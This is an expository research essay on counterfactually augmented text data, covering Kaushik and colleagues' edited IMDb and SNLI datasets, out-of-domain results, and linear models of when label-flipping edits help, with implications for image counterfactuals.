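# Lessons from counterfactually augmented text data for image counterfactuals

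## Shortcuts, distribution shift and edited pairs

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is training data for text classifiers, which assign each text one label from a fixed list. It combines ordinary texts with copies that someone has edited just enough to make a different label correct. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) paid crowd workers to write such copies for *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They hoped that classifiers trained on originals and copies together would stop relying on details that merely accompany a label. Researchers have since tried the same idea on images.

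Kaushik and colleagues gave an example of the problem in text and another in images. They trained simple classifiers, which add up a weight for every word, on film reviews labelled positive or negative. The word "horror" was among the strongest predictors of a negative review, and "romantic" was among the strongest predictors of a positive one, even though "horror" names a genre that plenty of people like. Their image example is a seagull on a beach. Image classifiers use the background to recognise the object in front of it, although a gull can also appear elsewhere, such as in a car park.

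"Horror" and the beach are spurious features because they predict the label in the training data but may not predict it elsewhere. A robust feature, such as the phrase "a waste of time" in a review or the shape of a gull's bill, keeps the same relation to the label in new settings. These definitions follow *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021). Kaushik and colleagues define spuriousness causally, calling a feature spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. The two definitions mostly pick out the same features, but if the word "horror" went with bad reviews on every website in the world, it would be robust for Joshi and He and still spurious for Kaushik and colleagues. Joshi and He's definition is easier to test, since a researcher can measure whether a correlation holds in new data.

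### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. They demonstrated one with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The small neural network they trained learned to use position.

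Researchers usually test a classifier on a random sample of the data that they held out from training. The network did very well on such images because the stars were in the same places as in the training images. This kind of test cannot separate the three rules. When Geirhos and colleagues changed the positions, the network did no better than guessing.

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test measures accuracy under such a shift, using data from a different source or domain. For example, Kaushik and colleagues tested their film-review classifiers on Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets.

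Distribution shift can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained an animal classifier on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed, motion-triggered cameras in the wild. The classifier got 19% of the animals wrong in new pictures from the same sites and 41% wrong at new sites in the same region. The mix of species was similar at both groups of sites, so it probably does not explain the gap. Scenery does not seem to explain all of it either. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new sites was still more than twice as high.

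Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to isolate the background. They placed photographed birds on pictures of water or land, and the classifier had to label each image waterbird or landbird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Background and bird agree in 95% of the training set, so a classifier could get 95% of those images right from the background alone. In a test with the same mix of images, a standard network scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Image researchers often report this second figure, called worst-group accuracy, in place of an OOD test on a wholly new source.

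Newer models still have the problem. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, on Waterbirds without training it on the task. They prompted it to ignore the background, and it scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on the worst group.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 public models that match images with text. Larger models tended to do better on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test (rank correlation 0.68). On car pictures where the background and a nearby object both mislead, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for the biggest commercial systems.

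### The two text tasks

Kaushik and colleagues built edited datasets for two tasks. The simpler task was sentiment analysis, deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. For this task, they used film reviews from IMDb.

The other is natural language inference (NLI). The classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide how the truth of the premise bears on the hypothesis. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the dataset that Kaushik and colleagues later edited, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Their instructions to crowd workers used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with three hypotheses:

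| Hypothesis | Given the premise, it is | Label |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | definitely true | entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | possibly true | neutral |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | definitely false | contradiction |

The last label makes sense only if both sentences describe the same scene, since other pets could be on a couch somewhere else. Bowman and colleagues therefore used photo captions as premises and asked workers for alternative captions to the same photo. The corpus has about 570,000 pairs.

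SNLI contains a shortcut similar to the beach. The workers who wrote the hypotheses fell into habits, and words such as "never" appear disproportionately often in contradictions. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It labeled 69% of examples correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. A classifier can therefore score well on SNLI while doing little of the sentence comparison that the task is supposed to require.

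Researchers often use MultiNLI, introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), as an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. It has the same labels as SNLI, but its premises come from several genres of writing, while SNLI's are all captions.

Many of the classifiers in these experiments are pretrained models, which have learned general patterns from a lot of data. Fine-tuning such a model means continuing its training on labelled examples of one task, usually with a new output layer. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained the text model BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, mainly by hiding words and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. RoBERTa, a 2019 text model, follows BERT's approach with more pretraining data. Both are small by 2026 standards; the BERT version that Kaushik and colleagues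 fine-tuned has 110 million parameters. The image studies often fine-tune a pretrained network too.

### Edits that flip the label and edits that keep it

Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove a shortcut. If every star sits in its usual place, adding a million more stars in that place leaves shape and position just as correlated. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel, 2020) makes this argument for using edited pairs. A pair shows what happens to the label when one thing changes, which neither member shows alone.

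A counterfactual example is an edited copy of an example that differs from the original in only one factor. The original is called the seed example. An image counterfactual is a counterfactual example whose copy is an edited or generated picture.

A label-flipping edit changes what decides the label and keeps the context. One of Kaushik and colleagues' workers edited a negative review that mentioned one of the "worst" scenes in a sports movie and gave 3 stars out of 10. The worker made the review positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and raising the rating to 8, but kept the reference to the sports movie.

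Le, Lal and Howard (2023), in *COCO-Counterfactuals*, extended this approach to images. They automatically replaced one noun in each caption and used an image generator to make a picture from both the original and the edited caption. For example, they changed "remote" to "toy" in a caption about a small child lounging with a remote in his hand. For a classifier that names the object in the child's hand, this edit changes the correct label.

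Keeping the rest the same is harder in a picture than in a sentence. If the generator runs separately for each caption, the child's face, his clothes and the room may also change. Le and colleagues therefore used Prompt-to-Prompt, which carries over part of the link between words and image regions from one picture to the other. Even so, human annotators chose the intended caption for only 67% of the pictures generated from edited captions, compared with 79% of those generated from the originals.

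A label-preserving edit changes the context but keeps the features that determine the label. Kaushik and colleagues cite a text example from earlier work on gender bias, where "the doctor ran because he is late" becomes "the doctor ran because she is late". If the label is the person's occupation, the edit doesn't change it. In images, the most common such edit replaces the background. Roder and Schweighofer's method cuts each bird out of its image, fills the hole, and pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. The birds keep their labels, so a landbird over water is still labeled "landbird".

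Whether an edit preserves or flips the label depends on the task. Replacing the meadow behind a cow with a beach preserves the label "cow" but flips the label "meadow". *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) describes a method that builds on this. A generator combines a shape, a texture and a background whose classes are chosen independently, and a classifier learns to predict the class of one of the three while the other two vary at random.

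Papers differ in what they call "counterfactual". Teney and colleagues reserve the word for minimal changes that alter the label. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) applies it to copies in which the spurious feature changes and the label stays the same. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) use both kinds of edit but call only the label-changing kind counterfactual. For these images, they remove the object, fill the gap to match the background, and label the result as, for example, "not a cat". This is an odd way to change the label, because no other class replaces the cat. Their "factual" images keep the object and alter the background.

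Each kind of edit can break a spurious correlation. Suppose 100 reviews in a training set contain the word "horror", 70 of them negative and 30 positive. Someone writes an edited copy of each review that reverses its label but keeps the word, and adds the copies to the set. The set then has 200 reviews with "horror", 100 negative and 100 positive, so the word no longer predicts the label.

Label-preserving edits can also produce the same balance. Suppose we add 100 romance reviews, 30 negative and 70 positive, then copy every review in both groups and swap the genre words in the copies. Again, 200 reviews contain "horror", and half of them are negative.

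The two edits require different knowledge and correct different faults. A person who flips the label must find what makes the review negative but does not need to suspect the word "horror", whereas a person who swaps the genre must already suspect genre. Joshi and He write that label-preserving edits keep a model from being over-sensitive, or reacting to changes that should not matter, while label-flipping edits make it less under-sensitive to changes that should.

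The edits in the human-edited text datasets, including the edited IMDb reviews and SNLI pairs, change the label, whereas many image methods change the background and keep the label. Results about one kind of edit may therefore not apply to the other, even apart from the differences between text and images.

The text experiments are a better place to start than the image experiments because they have a longer history and tighter controls. The most important control is the size-matched baseline, a model trained on as many ordinary examples as the augmented set contains. Without it, researchers can't tell whether a gain comes from the edits or from having more data. Chang and colleagues faced this problem when some of their label-preserving edits raised accuracy even on test images whose backgrounds fitted the label. They suspected that the additional pictures of each object were part of the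 reason.

Joshi and He describe the text results on new domains as mixed once the baseline is included. How much of this should someone training on edited images expect to see, and how much comes from how people edited the texts?

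## How the human-edited text datasets were built and what they first showed

Kaushik and colleagues recruited their editors on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They accepted only US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks and had more than 97% of their work approved. The final datasets include edits by 518 people, who were paid 65 cents an edit.

### Editing the film reviews

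The IMDb training set holds 25,000 reviews. Kaushik and colleagues left out the longest fifth to keep the editing manageable, then drew 2,500 of the rest at random, half positive and half negative. Two workers edited each review. The researchers showed them the text with its new label and asked them to make a small number of changes so that the label was accurate, while keeping the review coherent and avoiding unnecessary edits.

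The last condition is the one meant to remove the shortcuts. If workers could write whatever they liked, they might turn a negative review of a horror film into a positive review of a romance, and genre would still correlate with the label.

The researchers spent four weeks reading the edited reviews and rejected about 2% of them, because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. For 60 reviews they accepted neither edit, which left 2,440. They paired each remaining review with one accepted edit, chosen at random where there were two, and divided the pairs into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation (choosing a model's settings) and 488 for testing.

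They also sorted the edits into eight common patterns:

| Pattern | Original wording | Edited wording |
|---|---|---|
| Recasting fact as hoped for | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggesting sarcasm | "a deep and realistic view" | "a 'deep' and 'realistic' (who are they kidding?) view" |
| Inserting modifiers | "landscape and setting" | "predictable landscape and setting" |
| Replacing modifiers | "highly fascinating" | "highly expected" |
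| Inserting phrases | "hardly any action" | "hardly any action (or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)" |
| Diminishing via qualifiers | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Differing perspectives | "not all of the story makes full sense" | "some of the story makes sense" |
| Changing ratings | "3 stars" | "8 stars" |

Several of these patterns keep the original words of praise. The sarcastic edit keeps "deep" and "realistic" but puts them in quotation marks to reverse their meaning. "Realistic" then appears once in a positive review and once in a negative one, just as "horror" does. From that pair, a classifier that only adds up word weights learns to ignore both words, although "realistic" is usually praise.

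### How far two editors agreed

Two people edited each review, so Kaushik and colleagues could check whether both had changed the same parts. They marked every position in the original where an editor had replaced or inserted something, then divided the number of positions marked for both editors by the number marked for at least one. This ratio, called the Jaccard similarity, is 100% when both editors changed exactly the same positions.

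Agreement between editors was 25.5% over all reviews. At that level, two editors who each change ten places would have about four in common. Agreement was highest, at 41.6%, for reviews of up to 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and fell steadily with length, to 16.2% for reviews of more than 300. In a long review, the writer probably expresses the verdict in more places, so an editor has more ways to reverse it. The measure is strict, since two people who insert the same word a few positions apart count as disagreeing, but this is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

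Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) reached a similar result with a different method in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*. They built a program that searches for a small edit that changes a classifier's prediction, and compared its edits of IMDb reviews with edits by experts. The experts had changed about 15% of the words. The program changed a similar share, but its edits covered only about 30% of the words that the experts had changed. Part of the difference may be because the program aimed to change a classifier's answer rather than the correct label.

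A review has several possible minimal edits, but the dataset records only one. Kaushik and colleagues treat the edited words as a guide to what is causally relevant to the label, which seems fair. It is much less safe to infer that the unedited words are irrelevant, because a second editor of the same review would often have changed some of them.

### Editing the NLI pairs

For natural language inference, Kaushik and colleagues drew 2,500 sentence pairs from SNLI, split equally among the three labels. They asked workers to rewrite the hypothesis while leaving the premise unchanged and, in a separate task, to do the reverse. Each task required one edit to fit each of the two labels the pair did not already have, so a complete set has four edited copies of each original pair.

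One premise describes an older man with glasses who raises his eyebrows in surprise. The original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", contradicts it. To get an entailment, a worker wrote "The man wears glasses". The neutral version was "The man wears bifocals", which may or may not be true of a man with glasses. Workers also edited premises while keeping the hypothesis fixed. For the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd", a worker changed "elderly woman" in the premise to "elderly person", which changed the label from entailment to neutral.

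Three other workers then judged whether each edited pair matched its new label. If all three agreed, the researchers followed their verdict. Otherwise, the researchers decided themselves. They kept an original example only if all four of its edits passed, which removed about 9% of the data. The training set has 6,664 edited pairs, half with a new premise and half with a new hypothesis, made from 1,666 originals. *PairCFR* (2024), a later paper on training with these datasets, reports 2,266 originals and 9,064 edits across the training, validation and test data.

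In *CREST*, Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) later measured the quality of the edits by running existing RoBERTa classifiers over them. The classifiers' predictions matched the new label for 93.4% of the edited reviews and 93.9% of the edited SNLI examples, compared with 98.0% and 96.8% for unedited text. The researchers also measured how much the editors had changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. The reviews scored 0.14 and the SNLI examples 0.42. SNLI sentences are so short that even a small edit replaces much of the text, so less context stays fixed than in a review.

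Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, showed a sample of the edited NLI pairs to new annotators, three per pair, without the originals. The majority chose the intended label for 82.6% of the pairs and the label that the edit was supposed to remove for about 12%. The share with the intended label was lowest for edits from contradiction to neutral, at 73.4%.

Some of this is ordinary disagreement about what follows from a sentence. In one of Kaushik and colleagues' examples, the premise mentions a "lady with a baby and four other children", and the edited hypothesis is "The lady has many children". The label is entailment, which holds only if the children are hers. A sensible reader would therefore score well below 100% on the edited NLI pairs, which matters when interpreting the classifiers' accuracy.

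### Accuracy on original and edited reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on the reviews. The first two, a support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes, are simple classifiers that add up word weights. The third, a Bi-LSTM, is a small neural network that reads the text forwards and backwards, and it had no pretraining. The fourth fed word representations from ELMo, a pretrained model older than BERT, into a similar network. The fifth was BERT.

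The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the five. The first figure in each cell is for the original test reviews and the second is for their edited copies.

| Training reviews | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,707 edited copies | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both together (3,414) | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
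| 3,414 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 edited copies | 87.8 / 76.2 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

The Bi-LSTM trained only on original reviews scored 79.3% on original reviews but 55.7% on the edited ones, not far above guessing. Its answers did change for many of the edited reviews. If it had given the same answer to both versions of every review, it would have got exactly one of each pair right and scored only 20.7% on the edited reviews. BERT's accuracy fell by only about 5 points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that this is because its pretraining had exposed it to far more text, in which the spurious patterns of film reviews may not hold.

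Training on the original and edited reviews together brought accuracy on edited reviews to 92.0% for the Bi-LSTM and 95.1% for BERT. Adding more original reviews helped much less. The Bi-LSTM reached only 68.0% when trained on 19,000 of them.

These gains are less impressive than they look, because the edited test reviews came from the same pool of workers, following the same instructions, as the edited training reviews. An SVM trained on 1,707 edited reviews scored 91.2% on other edited reviews, while one trained on 1,707 originals scored only 80.0% on other originals. Edited reviews seem to be easier for a model trained on some of them. One likely reason is that workers often inserted the same words, such as "great", "good", "best" and "amazing", to make a review positive. A high score on edited reviews partly comes from learning those words.

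Models trained on the combined set scored about as well on the original reviews as models trained on the same number of originals. The SVM and BERT lost 1.4 and 1.7 points, while the Bi-LSTM, naive Bayes and ELMo gained between 1 and 4. With 488 test reviews, chance alone can move a score up or down by about 3 points, so most of these differences are too small to be meaningful.

Kaushik and colleagues also examined the SVM's weights. When they trained it on either half alone, its strongest predictors included "horror" and "romantic", as well as words such as "my", "has" and "script". When they trained it on both halves, none of these words was among its strongest predictors.

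Kaushik and colleagues' explanation is that people never edit such words because they are irrelevant. This cannot be right for at least one word on the list of supposedly irrelevant words, "even", which is among the words that workers most often removed from negative reviews. The explanation is better supported for the genre words, which do not appear among the most frequent insertions or deletions.

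Kaushik and colleagues also tested how much a model can learn from the text that editors left unchanged. They deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews, trained on the rest, and tested on complete reviews. The Bi-LSTM scored 60.2%, naive Bayes 59.1% and the SVM 57.8%, while BERT and ELMo were at chance. Because the unchanged text appears in both the positive and negative versions of a review, Kaushik and colleagues treat its predictive power as a sign of spurious patterns. Given how little two editors agreed, though, some of that predictive power may come from real opinions that one editor left in and outweighed with a new phrase, but another would have deleted.

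### First tests on new domains

The tweets, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews provide better evidence because nobody had edited them. The Amazon reviews came from six product categories, including beauty, appliances and software. Each table cell gives the accuracy of a baseline trained on 3,414 original film reviews, followed by the accuracy after training on 3,414 original and edited reviews combined.

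| Model | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| ELMo | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| Bi-LSTM | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, the exception being ELMo on Amazon, which lost 0.7 points. BERT gained 3.6 to 5.1 points, and the Bi-LSTM gained 16.8 on Amazon and 13.4 on Twitter. These gains came even though the augmented set had half as many distinct reviews as the baseline, and so less variety in films, writers and topics.

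This result made the method attractive, but Kaushik and colleagues report only one figure for each combination and don't indicate how much it would change if they trained again. When Treviso and colleagues later trained another classifier on IMDb reviews five times, its accuracy on Amazon and Yelp had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the earlier results vary by a similar amount, BERT's gains are real and ELMo's results on Amazon and Twitter show no change. However, results from a training set as small as 3,414 reviews may well vary more.

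The other weakness is that the test does not separate two possible causes of improvement. The edited reviews break the link between genre and label, but they also supply extra examples of general praise and blame, which make up much of a product review. If the extra examples have a large effect, a model might improve on Amazon reviews while keeping most of its shortcuts.

### Results on the NLI pairs

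For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on several mixtures and tested it on original SNLI pairs and on both kinds of edited pair:

| Training pairs | Original SNLI | Edited premise | Edited hypothesis | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 | 49.6 |
| Originals and edits (8,300) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
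| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 | 64.3 |

A model trained on 8,300 pairs from the augmented set reached 67.1% accuracy on edited pairs, compared with 55.4% for one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On ordinary pairs, the augmented set gave lower accuracy, 73.5% compared with 77.8%. Starting from 1,666 original pairs, adding four edits of each improved accuracy on ordinary SNLI by 1.3 points, while adding the same number of new pairs improved it by 5.6. Even training on 500,000 ordinary pairs gave lower accuracy than the augmented set on edited premises, though it gave higher accuracy on edited hypotheses.

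Edited premises are hard for a model that relies on the hypothesis. The original and its two premise edits share a hypothesis but have different correct labels, so a guess from the hypothesis alone is right for only one of the three. After training on 500,000 pairs, a Bi-LSTM given only hypotheses was right on about 69% of the originals. It must be wrong on both edits of those originals and right on one of the two edits of the other 31%, which predicts an accuracy of 15.5% on the edited premises. The measured accuracy was 15.4%, less than half of what random guessing would give.

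A model trained only on the hypotheses of the 8,300 original and edited pairs scored 44.0% on original SNLI, compared with 60.2% when trained on the hypotheses of 8,300 ordinary pairs. The edits had made the hypothesis much less useful on its own, as Kaushik and colleagues intended. But they tested NLI only on original and edited SNLI, so they did not show that weakening this known shortcut improves a model's performance in new domains. Huang, Liu and Bowman soon tested this in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) and found no improvement.

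### Whether a model can spot the edits

Kaushik and colleagues worried that a model trained on their data might learn to recognise edited text and apply separate rules to it. To see whether this was possible, they trained classifiers to tell originals from edits. On reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, BERT scored 77.3%, naive Bayes 69.2% and the SVM 67.4%. On NLI, where two thirds of the examples in each test were edits, always answering "edited" gives 66.7%. BERT scored close to that, with 64.8% for premises and 69.7% for hypotheses, so it could barely tell edits from originals.

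Given the figure for reviews, a sentiment classifier could still use genre as a shortcut. A network that can detect edits could learn that "horror" signals a negative review if the text is original and a positive one if it is edited, a rule that fits both halves of the training data. On Amazon or Yelp reviews, which nobody has edited, it would apply the rule for original text. An SVM that adds up word weights cannot combine two clues in this way, so the fading of "horror" from its strongest predictors does not show what BERT learned. BERT's gains on new domains suggest that it did not rely wholly on such a rule. Kaushik and colleagues' check measured whether a model can detect the edits, but did not test whether the sentiment classifiers used that information.

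## A linear model of why edited pairs should help and when they hurt

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, asked why training on edited film reviews had helped models on reviews of other products. They used a toy model with a causal feature, such as the words that express an opinion, and a context feature, such as the words that reveal the genre. A hidden variable affects both features and makes them correlate. For example, if studios spend less on horror films, complaints about the acting will often appear in the same reviews as the word "horror".

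### How noise shifts weight to the context

Linear regression predicts the label from a weighted sum of the features. If the opinion words determine the label, the regression gives them all the weight, because genre correlates with the label but adds no information beyond the opinion words.

This changes if the model measures the opinion words with error. If every coefficient and variance in the toy model is 1 and the causal feature has added random error with variance v, the regression weights are 3/(3 + 2v) for the causal feature and v/(3 + 2v) for the context. With no error they are 1 and 0. At v = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and at v = 3 both are 0.33. The context gains weight because it gives indirect evidence about the part of the opinion that the error hides. Adding error to the context as well moves weight back to the causal feature.

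Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on a limited sample represents text imperfectly, which has an effect similar to measurement error, even though a review contains no measurement error in the usual sense. For instance, a classifier that misses a sarcastic remark can still guess the sentiment from the genre.

They also consider the reverse order, in which the reviewer's opinion produces the words. The words are then an imperfect sign of the opinion, so the regression gives the context some weight even without measurement error.

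In both cases, editing makes each context occur with both labels. The context then correlates with neither the label nor the opinion words, so its weight falls to zero however much noise there is. In causal terms, editing is an intervention, which means that someone sets a variable by hand and its usual causes no longer affect it.

### Replacing words with noise

The toy model predicts that if the words editors changed in real reviews act like the causal feature, replacing them with random words in the training data should make a classifier rely more on the context and hurt it most in new domains. Replacing all the other words instead should make it rely more on the opinion, which should help in new domains.

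Kaushik and colleagues tested this on the 1,707 original training reviews from the 2020 study. They trained each classifier five times at each level of noise and averaged the results. The table shows accuracy in percent with no noise, with every edited word replaced, and with every unedited word replaced. The Amazon, Twitter and Yelp test sets contain equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so guessing gives 50%.

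| Classifier and noise | IMDb | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, no noise | 87.8 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 79.9 |
| SVM, edited words replaced | 76.7 | 46.5 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| SVM, other words replaced | 78.0 | 76.9 | 66.4 | 81.4 |
| BERT, no noise | 87.4 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 83.7 |
| BERT, edited words replaced | 69.0 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| BERT, other words replaced | 71.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 | 70.1 |

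The SVM behaved as predicted. Without the edited words, its accuracy fell by 11.1 points on IMDb and by 28.4 on Yelp, where it was close to chance. Without the other words, its accuracy fell by 9.8 points on IMDb but rose by 1.5 on Yelp.

The SVM trained without the edited words still classified 76.7% of ordinary film reviews correctly, but only 17.1% of their edited copies. It was using text that is the same in both versions, so it usually gave both the same label. The 76.7% may depend on the set-up, since the SVM did much worse in the 2020 study, where the researchers deleted the edited passages.

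BERT's results are less clear-cut. Replacing the unedited words lowered its score by 13.6 points on Yelp and 17.7 on Twitter, compared with 16.1 on IMDb. Replacing only 10% to 30% of those words raised its Yelp score by about 1.5 points. BERT represents each word using the words around it, so heavy noise probably also distorts how it represents the opinion words.

The pattern also weakened on a second set of film reviews, in which people had highlighted the evidence for the label without editing it. The SVM lost 16.9 points on Yelp when noise replaced the highlighted words and 14.6 when it replaced the rest. Longformer, a pretrained model for long texts, fitted the prediction much better, losing 26.4 points in the first case and gaining 3.9 in the second.

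For natural language inference, Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI pairs labelled entailment or contradiction. Adding noise to the words that people had marked as evidence lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on SNLI and 22 to 25 on MultiNLI. Adding noise to the other words also lowered accuracy, by 6.2 points on SNLI and about 5 on MultiNLI. The comparison is uneven because the researchers kept only pairs with at least ten marked words, and many of those pairs had few unmarked words.

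Human judgement seems to matter. When the researchers used a network's attention weights to choose which words to replace, the SVM's score fell by about 4 points on both IMDb and Yelp. The words that people chose mattered much more for Yelp than for IMDb.

The test is good evidence that edited words carry much of what transfers to new domains. BERT's losses suggest that the unedited words carry some of it too. Even a spurious feature can transfer. Kaushik and colleagues point out that a link between genre and sentiment learned from book reviews may fail for kitchen appliances but still hold for audiobooks.

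### Editing every robust feature

Joshi and He built a similar model to find out what happens when editors change only part of the evidence. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and it produces two groups of features, robust ones (xᵣ) and spurious ones (xₛ). With every variance set to 1, they follow normal distributions whose means depend on the label:

xᵣ | y ~ N(yμᵣ, I)  and  xₛ | y ~ N(yμₛ, I)

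μᵣ and μₛ are lists of means, one for each feature, and the identity matrix I means that the features are independent given the label. The squared norm of a list, the sum of its squared entries, measures how well that group of features separates the two labels. In a new domain, μᵣ stays the same but μₛ may change.

A least-squares fit chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error. With unlimited data, the weights are

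ŵ = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y)

where Cov(x, y) holds the covariance of each feature with the label, and Cov(x, x) holds the covariances among the features. Take one robust and one spurious feature, each with mean 1. Over the whole dataset each has variance 2, and each has covariance 1 with the label and with the other feature. Solving the equation gives both features a weight of 1/3. The robust model, which ignores the spurious feature, has weights of 1/2 and 0.

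An edit adds a vector to the features and reverses the label. Joshi and He's optimal edit shifts the robust features by −2yμᵣ and leaves the spurious features unchanged. For a positive example, this moves the mean of the robust features from μᵣ to −μᵣ, which is their mean for negative examples.

In the combined data, each value of the spurious feature occurs once with each label, so its covariance with the label is zero. The spurious feature's covariance with the robust feature is 1 in the originals and −1 in the edited copies, which also averages to zero. The fit now gives a weight of 1/2 to the robust feature and 0 to the spurious one, the same as the robust model.

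Joshi and He make a small error in justifying the size of the shift. They describe −2μᵣ as the shift that makes the flipped label most probable given the features, but that probability keeps rising as the shift grows, so it has no maximum. Instead, −2μᵣ maximises the likelihood of the edited features given the flipped label. The error doesn't affect the recovery of the robust model.

### Editing only some of them

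In Joshi and He's example of an incomplete edit, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. This entails the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis to produce a contradiction. Changing "two" to "three" would also have produced one, but the editor left "two" unchanged, so it appears under both labels. A simple classifier trained on this pair learns to use the verb and ignore the number.

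The same thing happens in the linear model when the robust features are split into an edited group with means μₑ and an unedited group with means μᵤ. The unedited features keep their values while the label flips, so their covariance with the label is zero in the combined data. The spurious features also have zero covariance with the label, and the fit drops them along with the unedited features.

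To see what this costs, let μᵣ and μₛ each have a squared norm of 1, and let m be the edited share of the robust part, so that μₑ has squared norm m and μᵤ has 1 − m. The weights are then:

- μᵣ/3 and μₛ/3 after training on ordinary data
- μᵣ/2 on the robust features and zero on the spurious ones for the robust model
- μₑ/(1 + m) on the edited features and zero on everything else after incomplete edits

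Joshi and He define a model's error as the average squared difference between its predictions and those of the robust model, measured in a new domain where the spurious features no longer predict the label. If v is the difference between the two models' weights, the error is |v|² + (μᵣ·vᵣ)², where vᵣ is the part of v that applies to the robust features.

For ordinary data, vᵣ is μᵣ/6 and the spurious part is −μₛ/3. The error is therefore 1/36 + 1/9 + 1/36 = 1/6.

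After incomplete edits, v is −μₑ(1 − m)/(2(1 + m)) on the edited features and μᵤ/2 on the unedited ones. The two terms of the error are (1 − m)(1 + 3m)/(4(1 + m)²) and (1 − m)²/(4(1 + m)²), which add up to

error = (1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

The table below adds the accuracy of a classifier that answers with the sign of its prediction, which the model also determines.

| Training data | Error | Accuracy in the new domain |
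|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.167 | 76% |
| Edits covering 25% of the robust part | 0.30 | 69% |
| Edits covering 50% | 0.167 | 76% |
| Edits covering 80% | 0.056 | 81% |
| Edits covering everything | 0 | 84% |

With these norms, edits that cover less than half of the robust part make the classifier worse than no edits. It stops using the spurious features, but it also drops some robust features, which hurts it more than dropping the spurious ones helps.

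Joshi and He's Proposition 1 gives a higher threshold, about 0.77, because of a step in the proof in their Appendix A. Expanding the squared difference between the two models' predictions requires the covariance between the edited features and all the robust features, and Joshi and He set the part that involves the unedited features to zero. But edited and unedited robust features are correlated in the new domain because both follow the label. Restoring the missing part changes the cross term from m to 2m/(1 + m) and lowers the threshold to 0.5. The qualitative conclusion still holds, but incomplete edits do less harm than the printed proposition implies.

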